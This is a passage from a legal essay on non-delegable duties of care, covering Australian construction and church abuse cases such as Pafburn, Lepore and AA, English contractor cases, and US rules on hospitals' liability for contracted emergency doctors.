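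Gordon, Edelman and Steward dissented. They thought section 39 stops people from shedding the duty they already have, and does not extend it to what subcontractors do. On their reading, somebody "carries out" work personally or through an agent, and the phrase cannot mean "agrees to have carried out". The Act makes it an offence to carry out certain specialist work without registration, so they reasoned that a head contractor who lawfully hired a registered specialist could hardly be carrying out that work itself. The legislature had also expressly excluded home-building warranties from the proportionate liability scheme, but not claims under this Act. The dissenters thought it would have said so plainly if it had meant to increase builders' liability and insurance costs so much.

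On the wording alone, the dissent is at least as convincing. The majority replied that the criminal provisions apply only to the people they specify, but this does not explain why "carries out" should have a wider meaning in one part of the Act than in another. The majority's better argument is about the Act's purpose. The minister had told parliament that the bill would improve redress for buyers and prevent builders from "delegating or contracting out of their duty". A buyer who had to pursue five defendants, some of them insolvent, for a share each would not have gained much.

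The majority accepted that, on the companies' own account of the facts, they had "entrusted" the checking of the designs to the council, and so would be liable for its mistakes as well. That result is still hard to defend, because a developer can choose its waterproofer but not the council that governs the site.

The decision left open whether the companies were liable for any particular defect. The owners still had to prove carelessness and loss, and Oxford Law Blogs' *Statutory duties of care for construction work* (2025) notes that the question of liability went back to the state's Supreme Court. Builders and developers can also bring claims against the people they think were at fault. The law firm CBP (2024) reported that many defendants had already done so after the state's appeal court reached the same result in December 2023. It also described doubts about how far that earlier ruling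 went, such as whether a developer would be responsible for a panel manufacturer it had never hired. The parties can therefore still dispute who was careless, but the flat owners no longer have to prove carelessness against every firm on the site.

### One party to pay

The best argument for these duties is that the victim can find the person who owes them. Someone who buys a flat knows who built it, or can look it up, but may never learn who sealed the bathroom floors. A licence strengthens the argument, because the holder has accepted conditions in return for permission to do something forbidden to others.

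The reasoning in *Eli* depends on licensed carriers having the money or insurance to pay damages. A licence alone does not guarantee this, but regulators can require it. A developer may set up a company for a single building and leave little money in it once the flats are sold, so the owners may also need a claim against the builder, as in *Pafburn*, or against an insurer.

The main objection, to which *Maloney* is open, is that courts may impose a liability the legislature never chose. Traynor left strict liability to the legislature because the details were too complicated for a court, yet he made careful motorists liable for their garages' negligence without asking whether the legislature had considered that liability. He would presumably answer that he was only adding a rule about contractors to an existing system. That is a fair point, but someone still has to pay for the rule, and a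 legislature can hear from insurers, garages and accident victims before deciding who should. In *Pafburn* the legislature had at least addressed delegation, though the High Court of Australia split four to three over what its words meant.

Clearer drafting could avoid much of this argument. "Not entitled to delegate" could mean that a person must do the work themselves, that they remain responsible only for their own part of it, or that they are liable for the carelessness of whoever does it. A drafter who wants the last meaning can provide that a person who gets somebody else to do the work breaches the duty if that other person fails to take reasonable care, however carefully they were chosen and supervised. A drafter who thinks it is enough to choose a competent contractor and supervise them can provide that doing so discharges the duty. Either version should also settle whether the person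 can reduce the damages by naming others as responsible, since that question reached the High Court in *Pafburn* before any court had decided whether the building was defective.

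## Side-negligence and deliberate wrongs by the contractor

A rule that makes a hirer liable for the carelessness of whoever does the work must also specify which of that person's acts count as part of the work. For example, a roofer may fail to put up a safety net, drop a hammer, run somebody over on the way to buy tiles, or steal the neighbour's bicycle. Judges call carelessness that falls outside the hirer's duty "collateral negligence", but they have never drawn its boundary clearly, and they have disagreed even more about deliberate wrongs.

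### The tool on the window sill

In *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood* (1912), a contractor's worker who was fitting a window left a tool on the sill, and it fell on a pedestrian. The English Court of Appeal held that the hirer was not liable, because the carelessness was collateral to fitting the window. The judges thought a hirer should be liable only if the nature of the work called for precautions, not merely because someone did it badly.

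Thirteen years earlier, in *Holliday v National Telephone* (1899), the telephone company had to pay when its plumber's lamp exploded in the street. In both cases, a worker was briefly careless with his equipment and hurt a passer-by. The usual explanation for the different outcomes is that heating solder in the street was itself dangerous to people there, whereas a worker can fit a window without putting a tool on the sill. But a worker can also join cables without dipping a lamp into the solder, and fitting windows above a pavement brings tools above people's heads just as surely as soldering brings heat near them.

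Foster suggests a better explanation, that the pedestrian in *Padbury* may have lost simply because nobody owed a non-delegable duty to people passing under an ordinary window job. If the person below had been an employee, to whom the employer owed such a duty, it would be hard to exclude careless handling of tools from it, because such carelessness is entirely foreseeable. The employer in the Jolimont yards case was liable for a rod that fell from a crane, which was not so different from the tool in *Padbury*. On that reading, the result in *Padbury* can stand without the idea of collateral negligence.

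### Whether the line can be drawn without circularity

American law has a more detailed test, set out in § 426 of the Second Restatement. A hirer who was not careless escapes liability if the contractor's negligence consists only in doing the work improperly, the risk it creates is not inherent in or normal to the work, and the hirer had no reason to expect such negligence when they made the contract. The section does not protect a hirer whose duty comes from a public franchise, such as the trucking company in *Eli*.

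Suppose the householder owes the passer-by a non-delegable duty because roofing above a pavement is dangerous. If the roofer puts up no net and a tile falls, the householder is liable because the risk is normal to the work. If one of the crew leaves a hammer on the ridge and it slides off, the householder is probably also liable under § 426, since falling tools are a normal risk of roofing and any householder could expect one. *Padbury* suggests the householder would not be liable for the hammer. If the roofer's van hits the passer-by on the way to the job, the householder is not liable under either approach, because the risk is an ordinary traffic risk.

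The last of Sumption's five features in *Woodland* requires the contractor to have been negligent in "the very function" that the defendant took on and delegated, and not "in some collateral respect". This test can easily become circular, because a judge can define the function broadly, as working safely above a street, to make the hirer liable, or narrowly, as fitting a window, to avoid that result. The same problem arose in *Biffa*, where the outcome depended partly on whether the job was "welding" or "welding among waste". In *Leichhardt*, Justice Callinan criticised the concept of collateral negligence as unclear.

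Foster discusses two scholars' attempts at a better test. Christine Beuermann proposes asking whether the contractor was exercising authority that the hirer had conferred, and Francis Santayana whether the harm was "the very thing likely to happen if the duty is not discharged". Beuermann's test suits a teacher and a pupil but helps little with the passer-by, because the roofer has no authority over him. Santayana's test works in both cases, and it avoids circularity as long as the court identifies the risk that gave rise to the duty before it looks at what the contractor did. If the duty exists because things fall off roofs, it covers harm from a falling tile or hammer but not harm from the roofer's van.

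This also explains why collateral negligence matters less when the victim is in the hirer's care. Suppose a contracted swimming teacher hands round sweets after the lesson without checking a list of allergies, and a pupil becomes seriously ill. Although giving out sweets is not part of teaching swimming, the school handed over charge of the child as well as the lesson, and a person in charge of children must not feed them things that make them ill. The school should therefore be liable. It would not be liable if the teacher knocked the child off a bicycle on a Saturday. Some cases in between will still be hard, such as the teacher offering a pupil a lift home, but the question is then what the school took on, which a court can investigate.

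### The stolen fur

Theft by a contractor is a deliberate wrong rather than ordinary carelessness. In *Morris v C W Martin & Sons* (1966), Mrs Morris sent a mink stole to a furrier for cleaning. With her agreement, the furrier passed it to a specialist firm, where the employee whose job was to clean it stole it. The English Court of Appeal held the firm liable even though it had no reason to suspect him.

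Lord Denning reasoned that a business paid to look after someone's goods cannot escape that duty by handing them to someone else. Lord Justice Diplock relied more on the fact that the thief was an employee. Lord Justice Salmon added that the firm would not have been liable if the thief had been an employee whose job did not involve the fur.

Because the thief was an employee, the judges could have reached the same result through vicarious liability alone, which makes *Morris* weak authority on contractors. The case also concerned bailment (holding another person's goods), which has its own rules. But Sumption treated it in *Woodland* as an example of a non-delegable duty, and the reasoning is appealing. Theft is one of the main things an owner fears when she hands over a fur, so a promise to look after it would be worth much less if it covered a cleaner who left the door unlocked but not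 one who stole it.

### *Lepore* and the argument that a crime is something more

The High Court of Australia took the opposite view in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003). A teacher at a state school had punished a boy by taking him into a small room, making him undress, hitting him and touching him indecently. The state's Court of Appeal held that the school authority had a non-delegable duty and that the assault breached it. A majority of the High Court disagreed, but it let the plaintiff, by then an adult, plead his case again as one of vicarious liability.

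Chief Justice Gleeson accepted that deliberately injuring people involves a failure to take care of them, but said that it "involves more". He gave the example of a hospital worker with homicidal tendencies who attacks a patient. He thought that a court that called this a lapse of care would be avoiding the real question of when an employer should be liable for an employee's crimes. Justices Gummow and Hayne said that extending the duty to deliberate harm would "sever the duty from its roots in the law of negligence".

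Silink (2026), in *The Scope of the Non-Delegable Duty of Care*, gives the fullest defence of this position, written while *AA* was awaiting judgment. She distinguishes an intentional act from intended harm. A person who chooses to kick a ball through a window without looking acts intentionally and may be negligent, but does not mean to hurt whoever is behind it. She argues that Australian negligence law covers only unintended harm. The textbook writer John Salmond called negligence and wrongful intent "mutually exclusive states of mind" in 1907, and in 1957 Australia's highest court said that someone struck on purpose could sue for trespass "and not otherwise". If a non-delegable duty is a duty in negligence, Silink argues, it cannot cover deliberate harm unless the rest of negligence law does too.

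Others feared that including crimes would turn the hirer into an insurer. When Queensland's appeal court faced the same issue in 2001, two of its judges said the wider rule would make the employer absolutely liable.

Justice McHugh, dissenting in *Lepore*, thought that if the state has a duty to protect a pupil and leaves that duty to a teacher, the teacher's assault is a breach of the state's own duty. Robert Stevens, the Oxford scholar, called the majority's view "indefensible", because a person cannot escape liability by showing that the breach was gross. Lord Reed argued similarly in *Armes* that if the duty did not cover deliberate harm, a council that owed it would be liable when foster parents carelessly let a stranger abuse a child, but not when they abused the child themselves.

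The weakest objection to McHugh's view is that it would make schools insurers. A child who trips in the playground would still have no claim unless somebody was careless, and a school would not be liable for an intruder whom no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Gleeson's point was stronger in *Lepore* than it would be in a case about a contractor, because the teacher was an employee and the court could deal with his crime through vicarious liability. If the attacker in the hospital is a contractor, that route is generally closed to the patient, because hospitals are not usually vicariously liable for contractors.

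The objection about coherence is stronger, because the boundary between negligence and trespass has practical effects. In a 1999 Tasmanian case, a woman sued her uncle for abusing her as a child. She was too late to sue for trespass but not for negligence, and the court let her plead the abuse as negligence. It is fair to worry about labels that change time limits, but that is a reason to make the time limits sensible, as Australian legislatures have since done for child abuse. It has little bearing on whether a school should be liable for the wrongs of the person it put in charge.

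Victims also depend more on the hirer when the wrong is deliberate. In *Gray v Barr* (1971), which Silink discusses for another reason, a man took a loaded shotgun into another man's house and killed him when it went off during a struggle. Lord Denning held that the death was not an "accident" under the gunman's home insurance policy. An abuser's insurance is unlikely to pay either, so the hirer may be the only person with money whom the victim can sue.

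### The gap that *Bird* left

For twenty years *Lepore* mattered less than it might have, because victims could hope to hold an institution vicariously liable instead. English courts had extended vicarious liability to cover wrongs by people akin to employees, and Australian claimants wanted their courts to do the same. In *Bird v DP* (2024), Australia's highest court refused, holding that a diocese was not vicariously liable for a priest's sexual abuse of a child, because the priest was not its employee. The claimant had not relied on a non-delegable duty because of *Lepore*, according to *How the High Court Redefined Institutional Duty of Care* (Nethery, 2026).

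After *Bird*, a child abused by an employed teacher might have a claim against the school, while a child abused by a priest could succeed against the diocese only by proving that the diocese itself had been careless. That is hard to prove when the abuser hid what he was doing, and harder when the events were decades ago and the people who supervised him are dead.

### *AA* and the presbytery at Wallsend

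In 1969, when AA was 13, Father Ronald Pickin, a priest of the Diocese of Maitland-Newcastle, taught him religion at Wallsend High School in New South Wales. Pickin invited AA and a friend to the presbytery, the priest's house beside the church, where he gave them beer and cigarettes and let them play a poker machine. He sexually assaulted AA there several times. Pickin died in 2015 without being charged over the assaults.

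The trial judge found in September 2024 that the assaults had happened, that the diocese was vicariously liable and that it had also been negligent. She awarded $636,480 and did not need to decide whether there was a non-delegable duty. *Bird* came out about eight weeks later and ruled out the vicarious liability. In April 2025 the New South Wales Court of Appeal overturned the rest of her decision. Two of its three judges thought she had relied too much on how vivid AA's account was. All three held that the diocese had owed him no ordinary duty of care in 1969, and that *Lepore* prevented them from finding a non-delegable one.

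According to the *Appellant's submissions* (2025) to the High Court, this meant that a church that works through priests it does not employ would owe the children in their care no duty at all, unless its senior officers already knew that a particular priest had assaulted children. A church with that knowledge could be negligent, but would still not be liable under either of the other doctrines. AA's lawyers added that many other Catholic dioceses had admitted owing such duties.

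On 11 February 2026 the High Court of Australia allowed the appeal by five to two, restored the finding that the abuse had happened and overturned *Lepore* on this point. In the leading judgment, Chief Justice Gageler and Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones held that the diocese had to ensure that reasonable care was taken to protect a child from foreseeable injury while the child was in a priest's care, supervision or control. The duty applied only if the child was in that position because the priest was performing, or purporting to perform, a function of a priest of the diocese.

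According to Lander & Rogers' *Non-delegable duty expanded*, the three judges relied on what the diocese did for its own purposes. It put Pickin in the position of parish priest and required him to become familiar enough with children to guide them as Catholics. It knew that children are easily harmed, and nobody else could supervise him. The judges saw no principled difference between the diocese's relationship with the children and a school's relationship with its pupils.

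The judges gave two main reasons for overturning *Lepore*, according to *Turning the page on Lepore* (Tsacalos, Pattinson and Wong, 2026). Vicarious liability already covers some crimes by employees, and an ordinary duty of care can already require people to guard against crimes by third parties, so it made little sense for non-delegable duties alone to exclude deliberate harm. The judges also accepted that a person can be liable in negligence for harm they intended, which Silink had warned of. They cited *McInnes v Wardle* (1931), in which a landowner was liable for a contractor who illegally lit a fire that spread next door. Foster notes that this case is only partial support, because the contractor broke the law but did not mean to burn the neighbour's land.

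Justice Leeming objected in the Court of Appeal that a common-law duty with no defence of reasonable precautions could not be reconciled with a 2018 New South Wales statute on child abuse in organisations. The statute, which applies only to later abuse, presumes that an organisation is in breach if somebody associated with it abuses a child, unless the organisation proves that it took reasonable precautions. Foster replies that two legal claims often cover the same facts with different defences. That is correct, but the statutory defence will now be of little use to an organisation if the victim can rely on the non-delegable duty instead. The better reply is that the legislature gave victims an extra claim in 2018 and did not set out to limit the common law.

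### How the judges differed

The judges agreed much less about the extent of the duty than about deliberate harm. The table follows Foster's account.

| Judge | Whom the diocese had to protect | Where or when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gageler, Jagot and Beech-Jones | Any child in a priest's care because of his role, Catholic or not | Anywhere, including on an outing | Liable |
| Gordon | Child parishioners in a priest's care | At the presbytery | Liable |
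| Edelman | Child parishioners who entrusted themselves to a priest | At least at the presbytery | Liable |
| Steward | Children attending church events | Official events only, so not the priest's home | Not liable |
| Gleeson | Nobody, under a duty of this kind | | Not liable |

Gordon wanted the law to develop in small steps and saw no need to decide about other children. She also disagreed with the leading judgment, which described a non-delegable duty as part of negligence law. She thought the duty depends on the defendant's undertaking and the claimant's vulnerability, and not necessarily on negligence law. Her view answers Silink's objection more neatly, because a duty with a separate basis can cover deliberate harm without changing the rest of negligence law. It also means that a claimant need not prove foreseeability to show that the duty exists, though foreseeability still matters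 in deciding whether somebody broke it.

Edelman relied on the difference between duties the law imposes on everyone and duties people assume. He inferred what the diocese had assumed from its conduct, much as a court works out what a contract covers. The diocese had given Pickin the presbytery and the power to invite children into it, had encouraged children to trust priests, and had expected priests to spend time with the young. Edelman predicted a "significant effect" on the common law, because his reasoning applies to anyone who assumes responsibility for another's person or property, and so would cover Mrs Morris's fur as well as AA.

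Justice Gleeson (not the Chief Justice Gleeson of *Lepore*) did not accept the comparison with a school, and said assaults like these were not an "expected risk" of what the diocese did. Justice Steward accepted that the diocese had a non-delegable duty, but not that it extended to evenings at the priest's house.

Steward's limit is easy to apply, since a diocese usually knows which events it has organised. But AA's parents let him go to the presbytery because the man inviting him was their priest. A rule confined to official events would also favour a church that leaves its priests' contact with children informal, and informal contact is where supervision is weakest. The leading judgment is also more convincing than Gordon and Edelman about children who are not Catholic, because part of a priest's job is to welcome newcomers and a visitor from another faith is no safer in his house.

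### What still limits the duty

The most important limit on liability is the function the defendant has taken on. A diocese is not liable merely because an attacker is one of its priests, as in Edelman's example of a priest who assaults a child who is a stranger to him. The leading judgment also refused to tie the duty to church property, a test that would have covered too much in some cases and too little in others. According to *High Court Appeal (Judgment)* (Circosta, Gilbert and Nair, 2026), the duty depended on how the child came to be in the priest's care. The duty can even cover an assault by somebody else, if the priest deliberately allows it.

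Salmon's remark in *Morris* helps with cases that *AA* left open. Foster asks whether a hospital should be liable if a contracted cleaner abuses a patient. The hospital gives the cleaner access to the ward but no charge of the patients, so the cleaner resembles an employee who had nothing to do with the fur. An agency nurse who abuses a patient while washing them resembles the employee who was entrusted with it. A patient abused by the cleaner may still be able to show that the hospital was careless in letting the cleaner roam the ward alone.

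The duty's reach beyond schools and churches is less certain. Lawyers Weekly's *The post-AA landscape* gives the example of a lone scout volunteer who takes children into the bush, and suggests that a court might not find enough supervision and control, because parents join such groups voluntarily and informally. This seems too cautious. AA's visits to the presbytery were also voluntary and informal, and a scouting association that sends a child into the bush with one adult gives that adult almost complete control. But courts do limit the duty in unexpected ways. In 2024 a New South Wales judge held that the education department owed no such duty to a disabled pupil injured at a riding session, although the school bus had taken the child there in school hours. Foster thinks that decision was wrong.

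Foreseeability is a weaker limit. The Court of Appeal had looked for evidence that the bishop or other senior priests knew of a danger, and Leeming did not think a reasonable bishop in 1969 would have acted as if "every priest was a potential child abuser". The High Court required only that the risk was not far-fetched, without proof that Pickin in particular seemed dangerous. Kevin Dillon, a priest who gave expert evidence, said that by 1969 senior figures in the church generally knew that some priests abused children, and the leading judgment inferred that bishops as a group ought to have known of the risk.

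Sparke Helmore's *High Court expands doctrine of non-delegable duty* explains that the leading judgment also described the relevant risk more broadly, as personal injury to a child in a priest's care, and that sexual assault was foreseeable in any case. If the broad description is enough on its own, the limit excludes almost nothing, because everyone can foresee that a child might get hurt. If the abuse itself must be foreseeable, the limit could still defeat some claims about events long before 1969, but it will hardly ever defeat a claim about events today.

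Good safeguards can protect an institution by preventing abuse, but they are not a defence if abuse happens anyway. The leading judgment treats a deliberate assault by a delegate as necessarily a failure to take reasonable care, and the institution is liable for that failure however careful it was. Law firms' advice to institutions is subject to this limit, including Circosta and colleagues' statement that institutions can still protect themselves by taking reasonable steps to look after children.

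This may improve the safeguards that institutions choose. Suppose 5 of an organisation's 1,000 volunteers would abuse a child if they had the chance, and a criminal-record check would identify only one of them because the other four have never been caught. An organisation that is liable only for its own carelessness might run the check and hope that a court thinks this is enough. An organisation that is also liable for abuse by the other four has a reason to adopt a rule that no volunteer is ever alone with a child, which works even if nobody knows who the four are. A court could say that a careful organisation would have had that rule anyway, but the victim would have to prove it, perhaps fifty years later.

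Damages are limited too, since the statutory limits cut AA's award to $335,960. Under the current New South Wales cases, a child who suffered the same harm from an employed teacher, for whom the school was vicariously liable, would receive the full $636,480. The court removed a distinction that had left victims of priests with no claim, but AA still received $300,520 less because the wrongdoer was a priest rather than an employee.

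### English law

English judges have said that a deliberate wrong can breach a non-delegable duty, but they have not yet had to decide the point. Lord Reed's remark in *Armes* was not necessary to the result, because he held that the council owed no such duty. Lord Hughes, who disagreed with him about vicarious liability, thought a non-delegable duty might well include a guarantee by the hirer that others will "abstain from deliberate tortious behaviour". Silink points out that Lord Sumption reviewed *Lepore* in *Woodland* without criticising its exclusion of deliberate harm. This is weak evidence that he agreed with the exclusion, since *Woodland* did not involve deliberate harm.

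The question is less urgent in England because vicarious liability there can extend to priests, foster parents and others who are akin to employees. It would still matter for a contractor who is truly in business for himself. Suppose one of the self-employed dentists at Rattan's practice had assaulted a sedated patient. The practice was not vicariously liable for those dentists but did owe its patients a non-delegable duty, so the patient's claim against it would depend on whether Reed was right. The people who said Gordon Bates had assaulted them during Barclays' medical examinations would first have to show that a bank takes job applicants into its care when it sends them to a doctor.

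## Hospitals and doctors who only appear to be staff

American hospital patients often face the problem that Hughes had with her dentists in England. An emergency room doctor who treats them carelessly may turn out to work for an outside firm, so the hospital is not liable as the doctor's employer. In *Terence Williams v. Dimensions Health Corporation* (2022), the Maryland Court of Appeals cited 2019 figures showing that more than a quarter of emergency doctors were independent contractors, a larger share than in any other specialty.

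English judges, following *Cassidy* and *Woodland*, would look at whether the hospital had accepted the patient for treatment, while most American courts look at whether the doctor seemed to be part of the hospital.

### What the patient has to show

Apparent agency makes a hospital vicariously liable for a contractor who appears to be on its staff. The hospital must have held itself out as the provider of the care, for instance by advertising its emergency room. The patient must not have known, or had good reason to know, that the doctor was a contractor. The patient must also have relied on the hospital, and courts disagree most about what counts as reliance.

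Courts draw on two texts. Section 429 of the Second Restatement of Torts covers services that somebody accepts "in the reasonable belief" that the hirer or its staff are providing them. Section 267 of the Second Restatement of Agency (1958) covers a person who represents that somebody is their agent and "thereby causes a third person justifiably to rely" on that agent's care or skill. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Power* (1987) explains that § 267 is arguably stricter because the hospital's representation must have led to the patient's reliance.

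Suppose a patient walks into a hospital that has never advertised and assumes, as most people would, that the doctors work there. A reasonable assumption may be enough under § 429, but § 267 requires the patient to show that the assumption came from something the hospital did. On the strictest reading, the patient must also show "but for" reliance, meaning that they would have refused treatment had they known the doctors were not employees.

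Section 429 is the last of the Restatement's exceptions for contractors, most of which don't depend on what the victim believed. *How the Apparent Agency Tort Doctrine Came Apart*, an American Bar Association article, argues that the section misstated the older cases on non-delegable duties. Courts that relied on the section then developed a special version of apparent agency for hospitals, in which patients often don't have to prove that the hospital made a representation or that they relied on it.

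### *Gilbert* and *Popovich*

On 8 April 1981 Jack Gilbert felt pain in his chest and left arm while lifting weights, and an ambulance took him to Sycamore Municipal Hospital in Illinois. He signed a consent form that described the people who would treat him as the hospital's physicians and employees. He asked for a Dr Stromberg, who was not on call, so a nurse telephoned Irving Frank, a doctor from the same private group. Frank's tests showed no sign of heart trouble. He prescribed pain medication and sent Gilbert home less than two hours after he arrived. Gilbert died of a heart attack that evening.

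Frank set his own fees and billed patients himself, and the lower courts ruled for the hospital. In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), Illinois's highest court reversed, holding that a hospital presents itself as the provider if it offers emergency care without telling patients that contractors supply it. A patient relies on the hospital if they expect it, rather than a particular doctor, to provide complete emergency care. The hospital can still escape liability if the patient knew, or should have known, that the doctor was a contractor.

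These definitions make the claim much easier to prove, since most emergency patients have no particular doctor in mind. Gilbert did ask for a particular doctor, who belonged to Frank's own group, so the hospital had some basis for arguing that he was relying on the group, but the court thought a jury should decide. In a later Illinois case, *York v. Rush-Presbyterian-St. Luke's Medical Center*, Justice Garman complained in dissent that it had become "virtually inconsequential" whether a patient had sought out a specific doctor. In 2017, the Illinois Supreme Court refused to extend *Gilbert* to the employees of an unrelated, independent clinic.

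The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020) deals more directly with "but for" reliance. Aleksandr Popovich went to an Allina emergency room early one morning with dizziness, blurred vision and trouble breathing. He had a brain scan and went home after about two hours. Later that morning he became unresponsive. He had suffered a stroke that left him with permanent brain damage. His wife alleged that two emergency doctors and a radiologist had missed the signs. All three worked for outside firms, but Allina had advertised "our" emergency physicians and a full-time radiologist "on staff".

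Allina argued that a patient must show she would have turned down the care if she had known who employed the doctors. The court rejected this and followed *Clark v. Southview Hospital* (1994), where the Ohio judges had pointed out that such a rule forces a patient to prove she would have risked death rather than see a contractor. A patient in Minnesota now needs to show only that the hospital held itself out as a provider of emergency care and that she looked to the hospital to choose the staff. Looking to the hospital is the only realistic way to rely on a radiologist, because the patient may never have contact with the radiologist, just as she may never have contact with an AI tool that reads the scan.

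Two judges dissented, calling the reliance requirement unworkable and the new rule inconsistent with Minnesota's common law. The majority cited decisions from 33 states that allowed claims of this kind against hospitals, with Colorado and Virginia as exceptions. It also answered Allina's warning about costs by noting that malpractice claims fell nationally between 1992 and 2012, while courts were making hospitals liable for contractors. That is weak evidence, because claims might have fallen further without those decisions. The better answer is that a hospital, unlike a patient in an emergency room, can set safety policies and require its contractors to indemnify it.

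### Making the duty the hospital's own

In May 1981, 16-year-old Brett Jackson fell from a cliff in Alaska, and a helicopter took him to Fairbanks Memorial Hospital. The emergency doctor, John Power, did not order tests that could have revealed damage to the blood vessels serving his kidneys. Nobody found the damage for nine or ten hours, and Jackson lost both kidneys.

Apparent agency was a poor fit for these facts. The hospital did not advertise, and a sign beside the admissions desk indicated that doctors from a firm called Emergency Room, Inc. worked there. Jackson remembered nothing of his arrival, but Power testified that Jackson had been talking and "completely oriented". The Alaska Supreme Court thought a jury could decide either way whether Power had seemed to be hospital staff.

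The court then held that the hospital had a non-delegable duty to provide careful doctors in its emergency room. State regulations required it to have a physician available at all times, and it had accepted further duties through its accreditation and bylaws. The hospital would therefore be liable for any negligence by Power, whatever Jackson had believed or read. The duty did not extend to patients who arrange to meet their own doctor in the emergency room.

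The regulations do not quite support this conclusion. They required a hospital to have a physician available day and night, and a hospital can do that even if the physician is careless. The UK Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Armes*, between providing care and arranging it. The Alaska judges reached their conclusion by reasoning that emergency care is too important to the community for a hospital to pass on responsibility for it. Moukawsher (2023), a Connecticut judge, reasoned in much the same way in *Hospitals are responsible for emergency room care*. He cited federal figures showing about 130 million emergency visits in 2010, only 7 percent of them non-urgent.

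Importance alone is a poor reason to single out emergency rooms, because heart surgery is important too. The Alaska state senator Rick Halford (1992), in *Sponsor Statement — SB 285*, objected that the reasoning in *Jackson* "logically extends" to other doctors who are not employees. A better reason to treat emergency rooms differently is that the hospital chooses the doctor and the patient usually can't. This is close to Sumption's requirement in *Woodland* that the claimant has no control over who does the work.

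In *Estate of Essex v. Grant County Public Hospital District No. 1* (2024), the Washington Supreme Court found a firmer basis for hospitals' liability for contractors in the state's licensing rules. Cindy Essex arrived at Samaritan Hospital incoherent with pain. Two contractors, an emergency doctor and a radiologist, failed to diagnose an aggressive soft-tissue infection, and she died within a day. A lower court had held that the hospital could be vicariously liable for the contractors only through apparent agency.

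The Supreme Court disagreed. Washington does not require hospitals to offer emergency services, but a hospital that offers them must set standards of care and oversee the people who deliver it. Hospitals must also give all patients "access to safe and appropriate care". That wording is closer than Alaska's to a duty about the quality of treatment, though it doesn't specify who pays if a contractor is careless.

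Texas refused to take this step. Rhea Sampson went to a San Antonio emergency room in 1990 after a brown recluse spider bit her arm. The first doctor diagnosed an allergic reaction. She returned by ambulance a day later, and a second doctor gave her more pain medication and told her to continue the same treatment. About 14 hours after that, she was in septic shock at another hospital.

In the Texas Supreme Court's *Baptist Memorial Hospital System v. Sampson* (1998), Chief Justice Phillips adopted § 267, declined to follow § 429 and rejected a non-delegable duty as unnecessary. He reasoned that patients could already sue the careless doctor, and could sue the hospital for its own negligence. Like Gray's similar argument against non-delegable duties in general, this reasoning assumes that the contractor can pay. Texas courts still use *Sampson*. Go Syfert's citation record for the case lists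 a 2025 appeal that quotes its rule on hospitals.

South Carolina combined the two approaches. Its intermediate appeal court had imposed an absolute duty on hospitals for their emergency rooms. In *Simmons v. Tuomey Regional Medical Center* (2000), the state's Supreme Court kept the name "nondelegable duty" but adopted the test in § 429, so a patient must show that a person in similar circumstances would reasonably have taken the doctor for an employee. This is effectively the test for apparent agency. It also applies outside emergency rooms, and in *Osborne v. Adams* the same court relied on *Simmons* to revive a claim about a premature baby's care in a neonatal unit.

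The medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of Torts allows courts to relax the requirements of representation and reliance for apparent agency, but does not oblige them to. It rules out apparent agency if the patient had a relationship with the doctor before coming to the hospital.

### What a form or sign can do

On both visits, Sampson had signed a consent form that described every physician at the hospital as a self-employed contractor for whom the hospital was not responsible. The emergency room also had signs to the same effect. She swore that she had not read the forms or noticed any signs, and that she believed a hospital doctor was treating her. Her claim still failed without a trial because, in Phillips's view, the hospital had done nothing to create her belief and had made reasonable efforts to correct it.

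The form in *Simmons* was just as clear, with the statement that the doctors were not employees in capital letters. P.J. McBride had seriously injured his head in a moped accident, and his daughter, who signed for him, said she was too upset to read the form. The doctors, apparently thinking that McBride was drunk, sent him home, and he died about six weeks later. The South Carolina Supreme Court let the claim continue. It agreed with the Ohio judges in *Clark* that notice must come "at a meaningful time", and expected other courts to reject last-minute notice too. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, an Illinois appeal court has also held that the context and timing of a consent form can affect its validity.

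The wording also matters. Under the form that Essex's mother signed, doctors "may be employees or agents of the hospital or, are independent contractors". Even a lawyer reading this calmly could not have learned whether Dr Davis was an employee, an agent or a contractor. Clearer wording would not now help a hospital in Washington, at least for emergency care, because its duty does not depend on what the patient knew.

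The table shows whether a hospital is likely to be liable for a careless contractor in its emergency room, assuming the patient did not ask for a particular doctor.

| Patient | Texas | Illinois | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no notice | Only if the hospital's conduct made the doctor seem like staff | Yes | Yes |
| Signs a clear form while calm and able to leave | No | Probably not | Yes |
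| Signs the same form in severe pain | Probably not | Depends on context and timing | Yes |
| Arrives alone and unconscious | Probably not | Uncertain | Yes |

A legislature can still make notice a defence to a non-delegable duty, as Alaska's did after *Jackson*. Hospitals had lobbied for a change since 1988. A letter sent with the Health Association of Alaska's *Legislative Summary — SB 461* (1988) reported that liability costs for the state's health facilities had risen from $3,147,000 in 1986 to $5,377,000 in 1988. The court didn't decide *Jackson* until October 1987, so the decision can't explain all of the increase and may explain very little.

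Under the Alaska Statutes' *Civil liability of hospitals for certain physicians* (2019), a hospital avoids liability for a doctor working as a contractor in its emergency room if it gives public notice and the doctor carries insurance of at least $500,000 per incident. To give notice, the hospital must post a sign at least two feet square in every admitting area, listing the contractors by name, and publish a notice in a local newspaper each year. The hospital remains liable for its own negligence, including in granting doctors permission to practise there.

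The insurance requirement probably helps patients more than the sign does, but the minimum coverage doesn't pay for all the damages when the injury is severe. If a boy who loses both kidneys has damages of $3 million and the doctor carries only the $500,000 minimum, the boy must try to collect the other $2.5 million from the doctor's own assets.

### Patients who cannot choose

An unconscious patient does not rely on the hospital in the ordinary sense, so courts that require reliance have looked for somebody else who relied on it for the patient. Section 429 also covers services that a third person accepts on the patient's behalf, which helps people like McBride who arrive with a relative.

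Terence Williams had no relative to choose a hospital for him when an ambulance took him to a Maryland trauma centre after a serious car crash. A surgeon there treated him negligently. The jury held the hospital liable, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, finding too little evidence that Williams had believed the surgeon was the hospital's agent. The Maryland Court of Appeals restored the verdict, with two judges dissenting. The ambulance crew had relied on the hospital's official designation as a trauma centre, which required it to have a trauma surgeon available. The court added that forms or signs explaining the surgeon's status would have come too late for a patient in that condition.

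The result is fair, but the reasoning stretches the idea of reliance a long way. The crew needed a hospital with a trauma surgeon, and state rules determined where they went. Nothing suggests they would have driven elsewhere if they had known who employed the surgeon. A simpler rule would make a hospital that accepts emergency patients responsible for the care given by the doctors it supplies.

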